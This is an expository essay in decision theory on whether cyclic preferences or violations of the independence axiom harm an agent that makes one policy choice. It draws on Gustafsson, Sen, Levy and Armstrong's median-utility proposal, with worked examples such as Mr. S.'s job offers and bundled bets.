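# Intransitive preferences and violations of independence in an agent that makes a single choice

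## What the claim says: one choice, two axioms

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and how likely it thinks various outcomes are. Its standard advice for choices under risk is to maximise expected utility. To do this, the agent gives every possible outcome a number (its utility), multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences fit this pattern exactly when they satisfy a few conditions, called axioms. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses four of them: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Transitivity rules out, among other things, preferences that run in a circle. Independence rules out a preference between two gambles that changes when the same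 chance of some third thing is added to both.

The usual defence of these axioms appeals to losses over several choices. As Wolfgang Schwarz puts the argument in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, agents who violate them "make patently bad choices in certain multi-stage decision problems". The best known of these problems is the money pump, in which the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. This defence may not cover an agent that makes only one choice. Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Median utility rather than mean?* (2015) proposed a single "ultra-choice" among all the policies the agent could follow, after which, he wrote, independence "doesn't apply". A commenter put it more sharply, writing, "Intransitivity breaks your decision system with a single decision point; dependence does not."

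Another commenter objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory was already about one-shot decisions, so moving from actions to policies cannot fix anything. This seems right about the theory as stated. Independence is a condition on how an agent ranks gambles, and an agent that picks one policy still ranks gambles, so the condition still applies to it. But this leaves open whether violating independence harms an agent that chooses only once.

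### The terms

An *option* is something the agent can choose. *Decision problems*, a text on what agents need to face a genuine decision, adds that the agent must also be able to forgo it. For example, taking the bus to an appointment is an option for someone who could also walk. The *menu* is the full set of options in one decision, such as ice cream and cake when the waiter offers only those two.

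A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as cake with probability 0.9 and no dessert with probability 0.1. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. A *mixture* of two lotteries A and C, written pA + (1−p)C, gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If A is ice cream, C is no dessert and p is 1/2, the mixture is an even chance of ice cream or nothing. If A or C has more than one possible outcome, the probabilities multiply.

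*Transitivity* is the principle that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A diner who finds ice cream at least as good as cake, and cake at least as good as fruit, must find ice cream at least as good as fruit. According to *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011), most major models of decision making share this principle, both those meant to guide people and those meant to describe them.

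The agent *prefers* A to B when A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. In a *preference cycle* it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker chooses between one lump of sugar (A), two lumps (B) and three (C). She cannot taste a difference of one lump, and when she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar for her health, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she can taste a difference of two lumps and has a sweet tooth, so she prefers C to A.

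*Acyclicity* rules out such cycles of any length. It is weaker than transitivity. If the coffee drinker stops worrying about her health and cares only about taste, she is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but still prefers C to A. Her preferences are not transitive, because A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, but A is not at least as good as C. They are still acyclic, because a cycle needs more than one strict preference and she has only one.

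These are all conditions on preferences, and an agent's observed choices are weaker evidence about its preferences than they may seem. *Intransitive Choices* (1996) proves that cyclic choices will occur if an agent's beliefs about the quality of the goods depend even slightly on which menu it faces.

*Independence* requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p above 0. The discussion under Armstrong's post includes an example of a violation. A diner offered ice cream or cake asks for ice cream. When the waiter remembers that there is a 50% chance the kitchen has run out of both, the diner switches to cake. He prefers ice cream to cake, yet prefers an even chance of cake or nothing to an even chance of ice cream or nothing.

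People often confuse this story with a similar one, as a commenter in the same discussion did. In that one, the diner switches from ice cream to cake when the waiter announces that there is also fruit. That diner is reacting to a longer menu. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom concerns what happens inside the lotteries, and places no condition on how a choice responds to additions to the menu.

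Last, an option is *maximal* if the agent prefers no other option on the menu to it. For the diner who likes ice cream better than cake, ice cream is maximal when the menu is just those two. A menu can have several maximal options. For the coffee drinker who cares only about taste, the cups with two and three lumps are both maximal, since the cup with one lump is the only one she likes less than another. The natural rule for choosing, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, is that an agent may rationally choose an option if and only if it is maximal.

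### How a policy becomes a lottery

A *policy* specifies what the agent will do after each thing it might observe. Suppose the agent will see a fair coin land heads or tails, and can then keep £40 or stake it on a gamble that pays £100 or nothing. The gamble wins with probability 1/2 after heads and 1/5 after tails. With two possible observations and two acts after each, there are four policies.

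Each policy fixes a probability for every final outcome. Take the policy "stake after heads, keep after tails". Half the time the coin lands heads and the agent stakes, winning half of those times, which makes a 25% chance of £100 and a 25% chance of nothing. The other half of the time the agent keeps its £40. The same arithmetic for the rest gives:

| Policy | £100 | £40 | £0 |
|---|---|---|---|
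| Keep after heads, keep after tails | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Keep after heads, stake after tails | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Stake after heads, keep after tails | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Stake after heads, stake after tails | 35% | 0% | 65% |

So an agent that settles its policy before the toss chooses one lottery from a menu of four. This is a *single policy choice*, a decision made before any observation that fixes everything the agent will later do. If the agent's utility is the number of pounds, the expected utilities of the four rows are 40, 30, 45 and 35, so it will stake after heads and keep after tails.

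The construction requires the agent to list its policies in advance. With thirty possible observations instead of two, and still two acts after each, there are more than a billion policies. Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility theory to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities, was aware of this problem. Ken Binmore writes in *Making decisions in large worlds* that Savage contrasted the proverbs "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". A small world is one where it is always feasible to look before you leap, and Savage thought it "ridiculous" and "preposterous" to treat every world as small. An agent that literally makes a single policy choice lives in a small world, so the claim about such agents is to that extent about an idealisation.

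### The two halves of the claim

The claim about transitivity is that a preference cycle can leave the menu without a maximal option. If the menu contains only A, B and C from the cycle, the agent prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C. For each option there is another that the agent prefers, so the Maximization Rule permits none of them. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) describe a person in this position as "frozen" because whatever he thinks of choosing, he finds something better. The same problem can arise when the options are policies. If the agent's preferences over the last three rows of the table formed a cycle, and it liked the first row least, it would have no maximal policy.

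The word "can" matters because a cycle leaves the agent without a maximal option only when, for every option on the menu, the agent prefers some other option on it. If the menu also includes a fourth option D that the agent prefers to A, B and C, then D is maximal. If the menu holds only A and B, whichever of the two the agent prefers is maximal.

A ranking that violates independence is still a ranking, so it has a top option on any finite menu. Suppose the agent starts with any option and keeps moving to another option on the menu that it prefers to the current one. If its preferences are acyclic, it never returns to an option it has left, so on a finite menu it eventually stops, and the option where it stops is maximal. This argument doesn't involve probabilities or mixtures, so it holds whether or not the preferences satisfy independence. It also doesn't require full transitivity, so the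 commenter who went on to conclude that a single policy decision "has to be transitive" was asking for slightly too much, at least if the agent only needs a maximal option.

Rankings that violate independence but contain no cycles are easy to build. *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* points out that any rule that gives each lottery a single number and ranks higher numbers first is transitive, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. Expected utility is one such rule. Ranking lotteries by their worst possible outcome is another, and it violates independence. Under that rule, £40 for sure beats an even chance of £100 or nothing, since the worst outcomes are £40 and £0. If each option is then mixed half and half with a sure £0, both mixtures have a worst outcome of £0, so the agent is indifferent between them, but independence requires it to prefer the mixture containing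 the £40. The agent can still choose among the four policies in the table. It takes the one that always keeps the £40, because the other three might leave it with nothing.

A maximal option is guaranteed only when the menu is finite. An agent told to name any whole number and receive that many pounds has no maximal option, however well behaved its preferences are. Having a maximal option also doesn't make an agent's preferences reasonable. An agent that follows the worst-outcome rule always has one on a finite menu, but it would turn down a near-certain fortune to avoid a tiny chance of losing a penny. If something is wrong with that, the problem is what the agent prefers, since it can still act on those preferences.

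### Two readings of "one choice at a time"

An agent that makes "one choice at a time" could be one that decides once and for all, as in a single policy choice, or one that faces many decisions and treats each as if it were the only one it would ever make. Gustafsson and Schwarz both call the second approach myopic. The claim is about the agent that decides once and for all. For the myopic agent, the answer is different for both axioms.

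If the offers arrive as a series of two-way trades, a myopic agent with cyclic preferences can always choose, because any pair of the three options has a maximal one. It will trade around the cycle, paying a little at each step.

For independence, a commenter on Armstrong's post worked out an example in which the agent makes only one decision. The agent prefers A to B, but prefers an even mixture of B and C to an even mixture of A and C. It has a 1/3 chance of facing a choice between A and B, and a 2/3 chance of facing a choice between the two mixtures. In both cases, the option it prefers carries a small fee and the other is free. If the agent considers only the choice it faces, it pays for A in the first case and for the mixture of B and C in the second.

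Viewed from the start, the resulting policy gives the agent A with probability 1/3 and the mixture with probability 2/3. The mixture splits evenly between B and C, so each of the three outcomes has probability 1/3, and the agent pays the fee every time. If it had chosen the opposite in both situations, it would have got B with probability 1/3 from the direct choice, and A and C with probability 1/3 each from the mixture. That is the same lottery without the fee.

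An agent making a single policy choice would have both policies available. So long as it prefers a lottery without a fee to the same lottery with one, it will not choose the policy that pays, and it does not need to accept independence to avoid that policy. The myopic agent could correctly reply that, in the situation it was in, it got the option it preferred and thought the fee worth paying. The waste is visible only from the standpoint before the agent learned which situation it was in. Both agents face exactly one decision in every course of events, but they differ in whether they make it before or after learning their situation.

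## Three options that beat one another in a circle

Some fairly ordinary ways of weighing options produce preference cycles. In 1955 Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described a Mr. S. choosing among three university posts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). In Gustafsson's retelling in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the candidate prefers A to B and B to C because he gets more prestige for slightly less money, but he prefers C to A because C pays a lot more.

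A mechanical rule can also produce preferences that run in a circle. Another example in the book, which Gustafsson takes from Kenneth May, is an agent that rates options on three criteria and prefers one option to another if it is better on at least two. Suppose the order from best to worst is A, B, C on pay; B, C, A on location; and C, A, B on colleagues. Then the agent prefers A to B because of pay and colleagues, B to C because of pay and location, and C to A because of location and colleagues.

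In both examples the agent can give a reason for each of its preferences, but it has a problem when it must choose from all three options at once.

### What happens to three ordinary procedures

Suppose Mr. S. must take one of the posts and uses a fixed procedure to choose. The most obvious procedure is to cross out every post that he likes less than another and take what is left. As the previous section showed, this rules out every post, because his preferences form a cycle.

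People comparing flats or job offers often do something simpler. They keep the first option in mind, compare it with the next, keep whichever they prefer, and carry on to the end of the list. This always produces an answer, but with a cycle the answer depends on the order of the list:

| Order | First comparison | Second comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | keeps A over B | takes C over A | C |
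| B, C, A | keeps B over C | takes A over B | A |
| C, A, B | keeps C over A | takes B over C | B |

Swapping the first two posts in a list doesn't change the result, so these three rows cover all six possible orders. Mr. S. always ends up with the post he looks at last, because he prefers each post to exactly one of the other two. The post that wins the first comparison has already beaten the only one it can beat, so it loses to the third. Anyone who controls the order in which Mr. S. sees the posts can therefore decide which one he takes. If he preferred A to C instead, he would get A in every order.

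He could also start from some post and keep moving to one he prefers until he can't improve. But from A he moves to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, so he never stops. If he limits the number of moves, his choice depends on the limit. Starting from A, he ends up with C after 1,000 moves and B after 1,001.

### The argument without a money pump

None of this costs Mr. S. any money. In the original story, the department head charges him a bribe for every swap. Philosophers have offered two well-known ways for him to avoid being exploited. Frederic Schick pointed out that Mr. S. might notice the pattern and refuse to keep trading. Edward McClennen suggested that he could choose a plan beforehand and stick to it.

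Gustafsson argued in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2013 that both replies are irrelevant. If the trades are irrational because they make Mr. S. choose against his own preferences, then no sequence of trades is needed to show the irrationality. In a passage quoted in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (Piper 2014), Gustafsson has the department head offer all three posts in a single choice. Whichever post Mr. S. picks, he has to "choose an alternative over which another is preferred". This violates what Gustafsson calls the non-dominated choice principle, which forbids choosing an option when the agent prefers another available option. Because the case involves no trades, Mr. S. can't escape by refusing or planning them.

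On this view, exploitation is only a symptom. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, compares this view with a remark by David Lewis about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them all. Lewis thought that an agent willing to accept such bets is irrational, even if nobody ever takes advantage of it, because it has contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

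The claim about transitivity needs this argument because a defence of acyclicity that relied on a series of trades would not apply to an agent that makes only one decision.

However, the non-dominated choice principle can't be right for every menu. The agent from the previous section that may name any whole number of pounds always prefers some other option to the one it chooses, and there is nothing wrong with wanting more money. Gustafsson raises a similar worry in his later book. He considers the idea that ending up with one thing when you could have had something you preferred is by itself a sign of irrationality. He rejects it because it would count people with clearly rational preferences as irrational in some infinite series of trades. He now relies mainly on exploitation, and says that giving an exploiter "a free lunch" is a separate worry.

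Another principle in *Money-Pump Arguments* makes this worry more serious. Gustafsson's summary of it is that there is no rational luck. If a combination of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation, then that combination is irrational in every situation. Together with an unrestricted ban on choosing dispreferred options, this principle would make it irrational to prefer more money to less, just because someone could offer the whole-number menu.

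The natural repair is to apply the ban only to finite menus. This restriction isn't arbitrary. An agent that wants more money has a best option on any finite menu, so only infinite menus cause it trouble. Mr. S. has trouble with just three options because of how he ranks them. The 2013 argument can therefore survive in a narrower form, although Gustafsson no longer relies on it.

### Do the preferences between pairs still apply?

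Levy instead objects to the assumption that Mr. S.'s preferences between A and B, between B and C, and between C and A still hold when all three are on the menu. Gustafsson had replied to an earlier version of this objection that we don't need to know which post Mr. S. would choose, because he would prefer some other post whichever he chose. As Levy says, this follows only if the preferences between pairs carry over to the larger menu.

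Levy borrows an example of intransitive preferences from John Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome (A) to mountaineering in the Alps (B), mountaineering to staying at home (C), and staying at home to visiting Rome. He prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home would seem cowardly when the alternative was mountaineering. If he has all three options, he can happily go to Rome, since choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured, not cowardly.

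An obvious response is that Maurice never had a cycle, because staying at home as a coward and staying at home with no suspicion of cowardice are different outcomes. Levy accepts this for Maurice, but says that we can't always distinguish outcomes this way, since then nobody could ever violate acyclicity. So he considers an agent that must treat "C when the alternative was A" and "C when the alternative was B" as equivalent, and therefore does have a cycle. Levy says that this agent might still regard "C when the alternatives were A and B" differently, and so be content with A.

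This is hard to justify. If the agent doesn't care whether it passed up A or B, why should it care that it passed up both? Mr. S. cares about rank and pay, and neither changes when the department head offers him another contract.

Levy also identifies the condition that the argument needs, Amartya Sen's "property α". It requires that if an agent may choose an option from a menu, it may still choose that option from any smaller menu that contains it. Suppose Mr. S. follows his preferences on each pair and takes A from the full menu. Then α requires that he may take A from the menu of A and C, but he takes only C from that menu. If he takes B from the full menu, the same problem arises with A and B, and if he takes C, it arises with B and C. So whatever he takes from the full menu, his choices violate α.

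If Maurice ranks Rome first when all three are on offer, the preferences he uses in that decision contain no cycle, and Rome is maximal. So Levy's objection shows that asking about pairs doesn't always reveal whether there is a cycle among the options an agent is actually choosing from. It doesn't show that an agent can manage with such a cycle. Levy also mentions that Mr. S. could pick at random or use some other protocol, but grants that he would still be irrational.

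### How much transitivity the agent needs

A commenter quoted in the previous section concluded that a single policy decision "has to be transitive". Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), which Piper also cites, gives the standard result for complete preferences, where the agent finds at least one of any two options at least as good as the other. An option is *best* if the agent finds it at least as good as everything else on the menu. Sen's result is that when preferences over a finite set are complete, every non-empty menu from that set has a best option if and only if the preferences are acyclic.

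If the preferences are acyclic, the menu has a maximal option M, as the previous section showed. The agent prefers nothing on the menu to M, so by completeness it finds M at least as good as everything else, which makes M best. Conversely, if the preferences contain a cycle, the menu consisting of exactly the options in the cycle has no best option.

Completeness is needed only to infer that a maximal option is best. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes someone who can't compare an apple with an orange, so she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Both are maximal, since she can take either without passing up something she prefers, but neither is best.

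If an agent has complete preferences and is never indifferent between two different options, acyclicity and transitivity are equivalent. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C. It must then prefer A to C or C to A, and acyclicity rules out preferring C to A. So "has to be transitive" is correct for such an agent if it needs to be ready for every menu. When indifference is allowed, preferences can be acyclic but not transitive, like those of the coffee drinker who cares only about taste and minds only the difference between one lump and three. Piper's reported proof that transitivity and acyclicity are logically equivalent therefore does not hold on the definitions used here.

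Strict preferences can also fail to be transitive without forming a cycle. Suppose Mr. S. still prefers A to B and B to C, but the extra $1,000 exactly makes up for the two steps in rank, so he is indifferent between A and C. Acyclicity guarantees that at least one post is maximal, and here only A is, since he prefers A to B and B to C. But a single pass through the list might miss it. If he sees the posts in the order C, A, B and changes only when he prefers the new one, he keeps C when he reaches A, swaps C for B, and finishes with B, even though he prefers A.

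### When a cycle does no harm

Sen's result is about every menu, but an agent that makes a single choice faces only one. Suppose the department head adds a fourth post, D, a full professorship at $7,000, and Mr. S. prefers it to each of the other three. He still has the cycle among A, B and C, but D is maximal. If he goes through the list one post at a time, keeping the one he prefers at each comparison, he ends up with D in all 24 orders.

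Step-by-step improvement is less reliable. From A he could move to C or D, since he prefers both to A. If he always tries the next post in the circle before D, he goes around forever, as before. If he picks at random between the two posts he prefers to his current one, he has a 50% chance of moving to D each time, and gets there after two moves on average.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about completeness. Someone who knows that she prefers one of five objects to the others doesn't have to decide how the others compare. She doesn't have to resolve a cycle among them either.

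D would still be maximal if Mr. S. were indifferent between it and each of the others. But if he preferred C to D, he would again have no maximal option, even if he preferred D to A and B. An agent choosing among thousands of policies could have any number of cycles among the bad ones and still have a maximal policy.

Gustafsson would still call these preferences irrational under his principle about rational luck, since Mr. S. avoids the problem only because D happens to be available. This may be a good reason to criticise his preferences, but it doesn't make D any harder to choose.

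### Ties among outcomes, cycles among gambles

One complication for an agent that chooses policies is that the classic money pump applies only to cycles of strict preference, so it does not defend transitivity as a whole, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. He describes Gustafsson's 2010 attempt to cover the other cases by replacing the three options with three lotteries and applying a dominance principle to them.

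A construction of this kind works on the coffee drinker who cares only about taste. Suppose that the weather decides how much sugar she gets, and she can choose among these gambles:

| Gamble | Rain (50%) | Cloud (30%) | Sun (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| G2 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| G3 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

If it rains or is cloudy, she doesn't mind whether she has the cup from G1 or G2, and if it is sunny, she prefers the cup from G1. By a dominance principle, she should prefer a gamble that is at least as good for her in every kind of weather and better in one, so she should prefer G1 to G2. By the same reasoning, she should prefer G2 to G3, and G3 to G1. Her preferences among gambles then form a cycle, even though her preferences among cups are acyclic. If these three gambles are her menu, she has no maximal option.

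She could avoid this by giving up dominance. If the three kinds of weather were equally likely, each gamble would give her every cup with probability 1/3. The gambles would then be the same lottery, so an agent that cares only about probabilities would have to be indifferent among them, even when dominance ranks one above another. But anyone who wants to keep dominance can't treat intransitive indifference as harmless. Policies lead to lotteries, so preferences over lotteries have to be acyclic, and checking only preferences over final outcomes isn't enough.

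### Rules for picking anyway

If none of the posts is maximal, Mr. S. can still use a different rule. One option *beats* another if the agent prefers it to the other. The *top cycle* is the smallest non-empty set of options whose members each beat everything outside it. On the menu of A, B and C, this is the whole menu, since no smaller set works. If D is added, the top cycle is just D. One option *covers* another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats, and the *uncovered set* contains every option that no rival covers. C beats A but not B, which A beats, so C doesn't cover A. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so all three posts are uncovered.

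Gustafsson takes the second of these, which he calls the Uncovered-Choice Rule, from Thomas Schwartz. Schwartz had also proposed a rule that agrees with the top cycle when there are no ties. On larger menus, the top cycle and the uncovered set can differ. For instance, the top cycle can include a version of A that costs a small fee, which the uncovered set excludes.

The Uncovered-Choice Rule always permits at least one option on a finite menu. If one option covers another, it beats that option and everything that option beats, so it beats strictly more options. An option that beats at least as many options as any other therefore can't be covered. This argument doesn't assume that preferences are acyclic or transitive, so an agent with a cycle can have a well-defined decision procedure. If "breaks your decision system" means that it can't, the commenter was wrong.

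But on the menu of A, B and C, both rules permit all three posts, so Mr. S. has to pick one in some other way, such as by alphabetical order or by drawing lots. (Whether he might prefer the draw itself to any of the posts is a further question.) The rules can exclude bad options outside the cycle, but his preferences within it have no effect on what he does, so he will act exactly as he would if he were indifferent among all three.

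### Is it a failure, or only something to regret?

Suppose Mr. S draws lots and takes A. He would rather have had C, which was also available. If an agent with a maximal option did this, it would clearly be making a mistake, and we could say what it should have done instead. We can't say that for Mr. S, because if he had taken C he would rather have had B, and if he had taken B he would rather have had A. The complaint against taking A applies equally to every option, so it gives him no reason to have chosen differently and seems to amount only to regret.

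The original example may have been meant to show only that Mr. S. would regret any choice from the three posts, which is how Gustafsson reads Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. Gustafsson adds that this may itself be a sign of irrationality, and cites Gordon Tullock for an argument that it is.

The criticism is more convincing when directed at the preferences. Gustafsson discusses a money pump in which the agent pays at the first opportunity. He agrees that paying seems rational given the agent's preferences, but says the argument is aimed at the structure of those preferences. Similarly, Mr. S.'s preferences may be defective even if he is doing as well as anyone could with them. Preferences are supposed to help an agent choose. His preferences do help him choose between any two of the posts, but when all three are available, they give him an objection to every choice.

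In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz questions whether being exploited proves that an agent is irrational, and suggests that rationality in action is a local requirement, not a global one. This could help defend an agent whose choices are each reasonable but add up to a loss. It doesn't help Mr. S., because he makes only one choice and the objection is to what happens within it.

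How bad a cycle is depends on the agent's rule for choosing. If its only rule is to take an option to which it prefers nothing else, a cycle at the top of the menu leaves it unable to choose. If it has a fallback rule, it can choose, but its preferences won't explain why it took one option in the cycle rather than another. A violation of independence is different because it doesn't leave a finite menu without a maximal option.

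### Could a cycle be a preference at all?

Some people would deny that Mr. S. has these preferences because they take preferences to be transitive by definition. Piper reaches a related conclusion from the theory of revealed preference, which holds that an agent's preferences are whatever its choices reveal. If Mr. S. makes only one choice, then the post he takes is the one he most prefers, and no other choice could form a cycle with it. If he made other choices earlier, then the story involves more than one choice. On this view, an agent that makes a single choice couldn't have a preference cycle, and the claim about transitivity would apply to no such agent.

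But Mr. S. may know which post he would take from each pair before anyone offers him one. If preferences include dispositions like this, his preferences are already cyclic when he makes his single choice. Piper says that anyone who rejects revealed preference needs another account of how Mr. S. could choose one post while preferring another. Dispositions seem to provide one, because he could take A from a menu of three and still be disposed to take C from a menu of A and C.

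A better argument for the definition is that we need a word for whatever guides choice. Even if "preference" allowed cycles, we might still want an acyclic notion to describe agents that manage to choose. Sen's result gives this argument some support, since acyclicity is what guarantees a best option on every finite menu. But it supports requiring acyclicity, not transitivity. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste chooses without difficulty, and it would be odd to say that she has no preferences about sugar.

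Gustafsson notes that Broome defines "equally good as" so that it must be transitive. He declines to do the same for preference, because he wants to defend transitivity rather than make it true by definition. This seems wise, because if we stopped calling Mr. S.'s three attitudes preferences, he would still have them and still not know which post to take.

The definitional view is more useful for an agent that seems to like going in circles. Suppose someone happily swaps post A for post C, C for B and B for A, year after year, because she enjoys the change. She doesn't have to prefer each new post to the last, and her preferences over whole histories (complete courses of events) may still be acyclic. This description especially suits an agent that makes a single policy choice, because its options already cover everything it will later do. It can rank the policy of moving every year above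 the policies of staying put, and that ranking has no cycle.

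## Choosing one policy by its median result

In *Median utility rather than mean?*, Stuart Armstrong proposed an agent that lists every policy it could follow, works out the median result of each, and chooses the policy with the highest median. Because it ranks policies by a single number, it can't have a preference cycle, but it does violate independence. Armstrong thought this violation didn't matter for an agent that makes only one choice.

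The median of a lottery is the first outcome, counting up from the worst, at which the running total of probabilities is at least one half. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) studies a family of rules that use some other fraction in place of one half. An outcome found this way is called a quantile, and the worst-outcome rule from the first section uses the lowest quantile.

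Armstrong liked the median for several reasons. The agent needs to know only which outcomes are better than which, not by how much, so it can compare things like careers or school grades, which have an order but no obvious numbers. The median also exists for every lottery, while some lotteries have such extreme outcomes that they have no expected utility. Above all, a median maximiser turns down "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for a small sum and promises an astronomical reward that he will almost certainly not deliver. The reward is too unlikely to affect the median, whereas an expected utility maximiser whose utilities have no upper limit may have to pay him if the promise is large enough.

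### Four lotteries on one menu

Suppose A is £10 for sure, and B is £20 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Now mix each with a 0.4 chance of nothing, and call the results A′ and B′.

| Lottery | Outcomes | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 for sure | £10 | £10 |
| B | 60% chance of £20, 40% chance of £0 | £20 | £12 |
| A′ | 60% chance of £10, 40% chance of £0 | £10 | £6 |
| B′ | 36% chance of £20, 64% chance of £0 | £0 | £7.20 |

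The agent prefers B to A, so independence requires it to prefer B′ to A′. But it prefers A′ to B′. Mixing cuts the chance of £20 from 60% to 36% and the chance of £10 from 100% to 60%. The preference reverses because the agent ranks options by their medians, and only the chance of £20 falls below one half.

The agent can still choose if all four lotteries are on one menu. It takes B, ranks A and A′ equal second, and ranks B′ last. Adding A′ and B′ to a menu of A and B doesn't change its choice, because a lottery's median doesn't depend on the other options. Armstrong made a similar point in the discussion under his post.

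The agent also violates continuity, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Continuity requires some mixture of £20 and £0 to be exactly as good as a sure £10, but every such mixture has a median of £20 or £0. This doesn't stop the agent from choosing from the four lotteries either.

The tie between A and A′ is more worrying. If B were not available, the agent would be just as happy with a 60% chance of £10 as with £10 for sure.

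### What changes when the bets come together

Suppose a bet costs £1 and returns £3 with probability 0.4. The agent ends up £2 ahead if it wins and £1 behind if it loses. It gains 20p on average, but it is more likely to lose than to win, so the median is −£1. The agent therefore refuses the bet if it is the only one it will ever face.

Now suppose the agent can take 100 of these bets, with independent results, and must decide about all of them together. If it wins w of them, it gains 3w − 100 pounds. The median number of wins is 40, so the median gain is £20. Refusing them all has a median gain of £0, so the agent prefers to take all 100. Its chance of losing money overall is about 9%.

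The medians of the separate bets don't add up to the median of the total. If they did, the total would be −£100. An agent that considered each bet as if it were the only one would refuse all of them and gain nothing, while an agent choosing a whole policy looks at the total. Two bets are already enough to make a difference. There is a 64% chance of winning at least one, so the median gain from taking both is £1. (If the bets arrive one at a time, the agent also has to keep to its policy when it reaches the last one.)

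The median maximiser still doesn't behave exactly like an agent that maximises expected money. If it can choose how many of the 100 bets to take, it takes 99. The median number of wins is still 40, and it saves the £1 stake on the last bet, so the median gain rises to £21. Armstrong estimated that an agent offered n deals, each costing £q and paying £1 with a higher probability p, accepts at least n − 1/(p − q) of them. Scaled down to a £1 prize, each bet here costs a third of a pound, so the estimate is at least 85 out of 100.

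This works only if the bets' results are independent. If a single draw settled all 100 bets, the agent would have a 40% chance of gaining £200 and a 60% chance of losing £100. The median would be −£100, so the agent would refuse.

### Expected utility by another route

Armstrong proved a more general result in an earlier post, *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009). He assumed that the agent already has a utility function and that its lotteries pay out in utility, so the lotteries' results can be added together. He replaced independence with two conditions.

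The first condition is about lotteries with a small standard deviation, a measure of how far outcomes typically fall from the mean. For every ε above 0 there must be some δ above 0 such that the agent prefers any lottery with a positive mean μ and a standard deviation below δμ to getting (1−ε)μ for sure. In other words, if a lottery is almost certain to pay close to its mean, the agent values it at close to its mean. The other condition is that the agent is "not risk loving", which means it never prefers a lottery with a positive mean to getting that mean for sure.

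Suppose such an agent faces n independent lotteries, each with the same mean β > 0 and a standard deviation below a fixed limit K. Armstrong proved that the proportion of lotteries the agent must accept approaches 1 as n grows.

The total of all n lotteries has mean nβ and a standard deviation below K√n. As n grows, the mean grows faster than the standard deviation, so the total's spread eventually becomes small enough, relative to its mean, for the agent to prefer the total to a guaranteed (1−ε)nβ. If the agent refused more than a proportion ε of the lotteries, the rest would have a total mean of at most (1−ε)nβ. Since the agent isn't risk loving, it wouldn't prefer the rest to a guaranteed (1−ε)nβ, so it would prefer to take all n lotteries. Armstrong extended the result to lotteries with different means, as long as every mean is above some fixed positive amount.

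This theorem doesn't cover the median maximiser, because it can be risk loving. For example, it values lottery B at £20, although the lottery's mean is only £12. But a similar argument does cover it, because the median of a lottery is never more than one standard deviation from its mean, a fact Armstrong uses in the 2015 post. So the total of all n lotteries has a median of at least nβ − K√n. If the agent refuses more than a proportion ε of them, the median is at most (1−ε)nβ + K√n. Taking every lottery is therefore better once εβ√n is greater than 2K.

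For the £1 bets, β is 0.2 and K can be about 1.47. For this argument to guarantee that the agent refuses no more than a tenth of them, n has to be about 21,600. This bound is very cautious, since the agent with 100 bets available refused only one.

One commenter objected that some distributions have no finite standard deviation, so the argument doesn't apply to them. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, which looks like an ordinary bell curve but has much heavier tails. Armstrong replied that it is a poor example for anyone defending the mean, because it has a median but no mean. This is a reasonable defence of using medians, but the theorem still doesn't cover such distributions, so an agent that violates independence has no general reason to end up close to expected utility when it faces them.

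### The worse half of the outcomes

Armstrong raised the best-known problem himself. Suppose that wearing a seat belt is a small nuisance, and that not wearing one adds a tiny risk of death to every car journey, which adds up to less than 50% over a lifetime. The median maximiser will never wear a seat belt, since it will probably survive either way and would rather avoid the nuisance.

Armstrong replied that the agent doesn't choose a policy for seat belts alone. It also has to decide whether to look before crossing the road, smoke, or walk near the edges of tall buildings. If it took no precautions, it would probably die from one of these risks, so it takes enough precautions to bring the total risk of death just below 50%. Armstrong admitted that this is still a very high risk, and then added injuries to the example. If the agent minds even a light injury more than all the nuisance of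 avoiding one, it will keep its total chance of injury or death below 50%. Light injuries are far more common than deaths, so he thought this would make death very unlikely.

A commenter called AlexMennen answered in *Median utility rather than mean?* that the agent still has no reason to prefer a light injury to death. Suppose one policy gives it a 49% chance of death, another gives it a 49% chance of a light injury, and the two are the same in the other 51% of cases. The medians are equal, so the agent is indifferent. If it has to reduce its total chance of harm, it will do so with as little annoyance as possible, so it will prefer a precaution that cuts the chance of light injury by ten percentage points to an equally annoying one that cuts the chance of death by eight.

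Armstrong replied that it is easy to invent single choices in which the median does badly, and that his claim was about agents that combine many decisions. That is a good answer if AlexMennen's lotteries describe one decision among many, but they can equally describe the outcomes of two whole policies, each covering every decision in the agent's life. In that case there are no other decisions to combine them with. Armstrong could still say that agents rarely face a choice between two such policies, but that claim about the world doesn't defend the rule.

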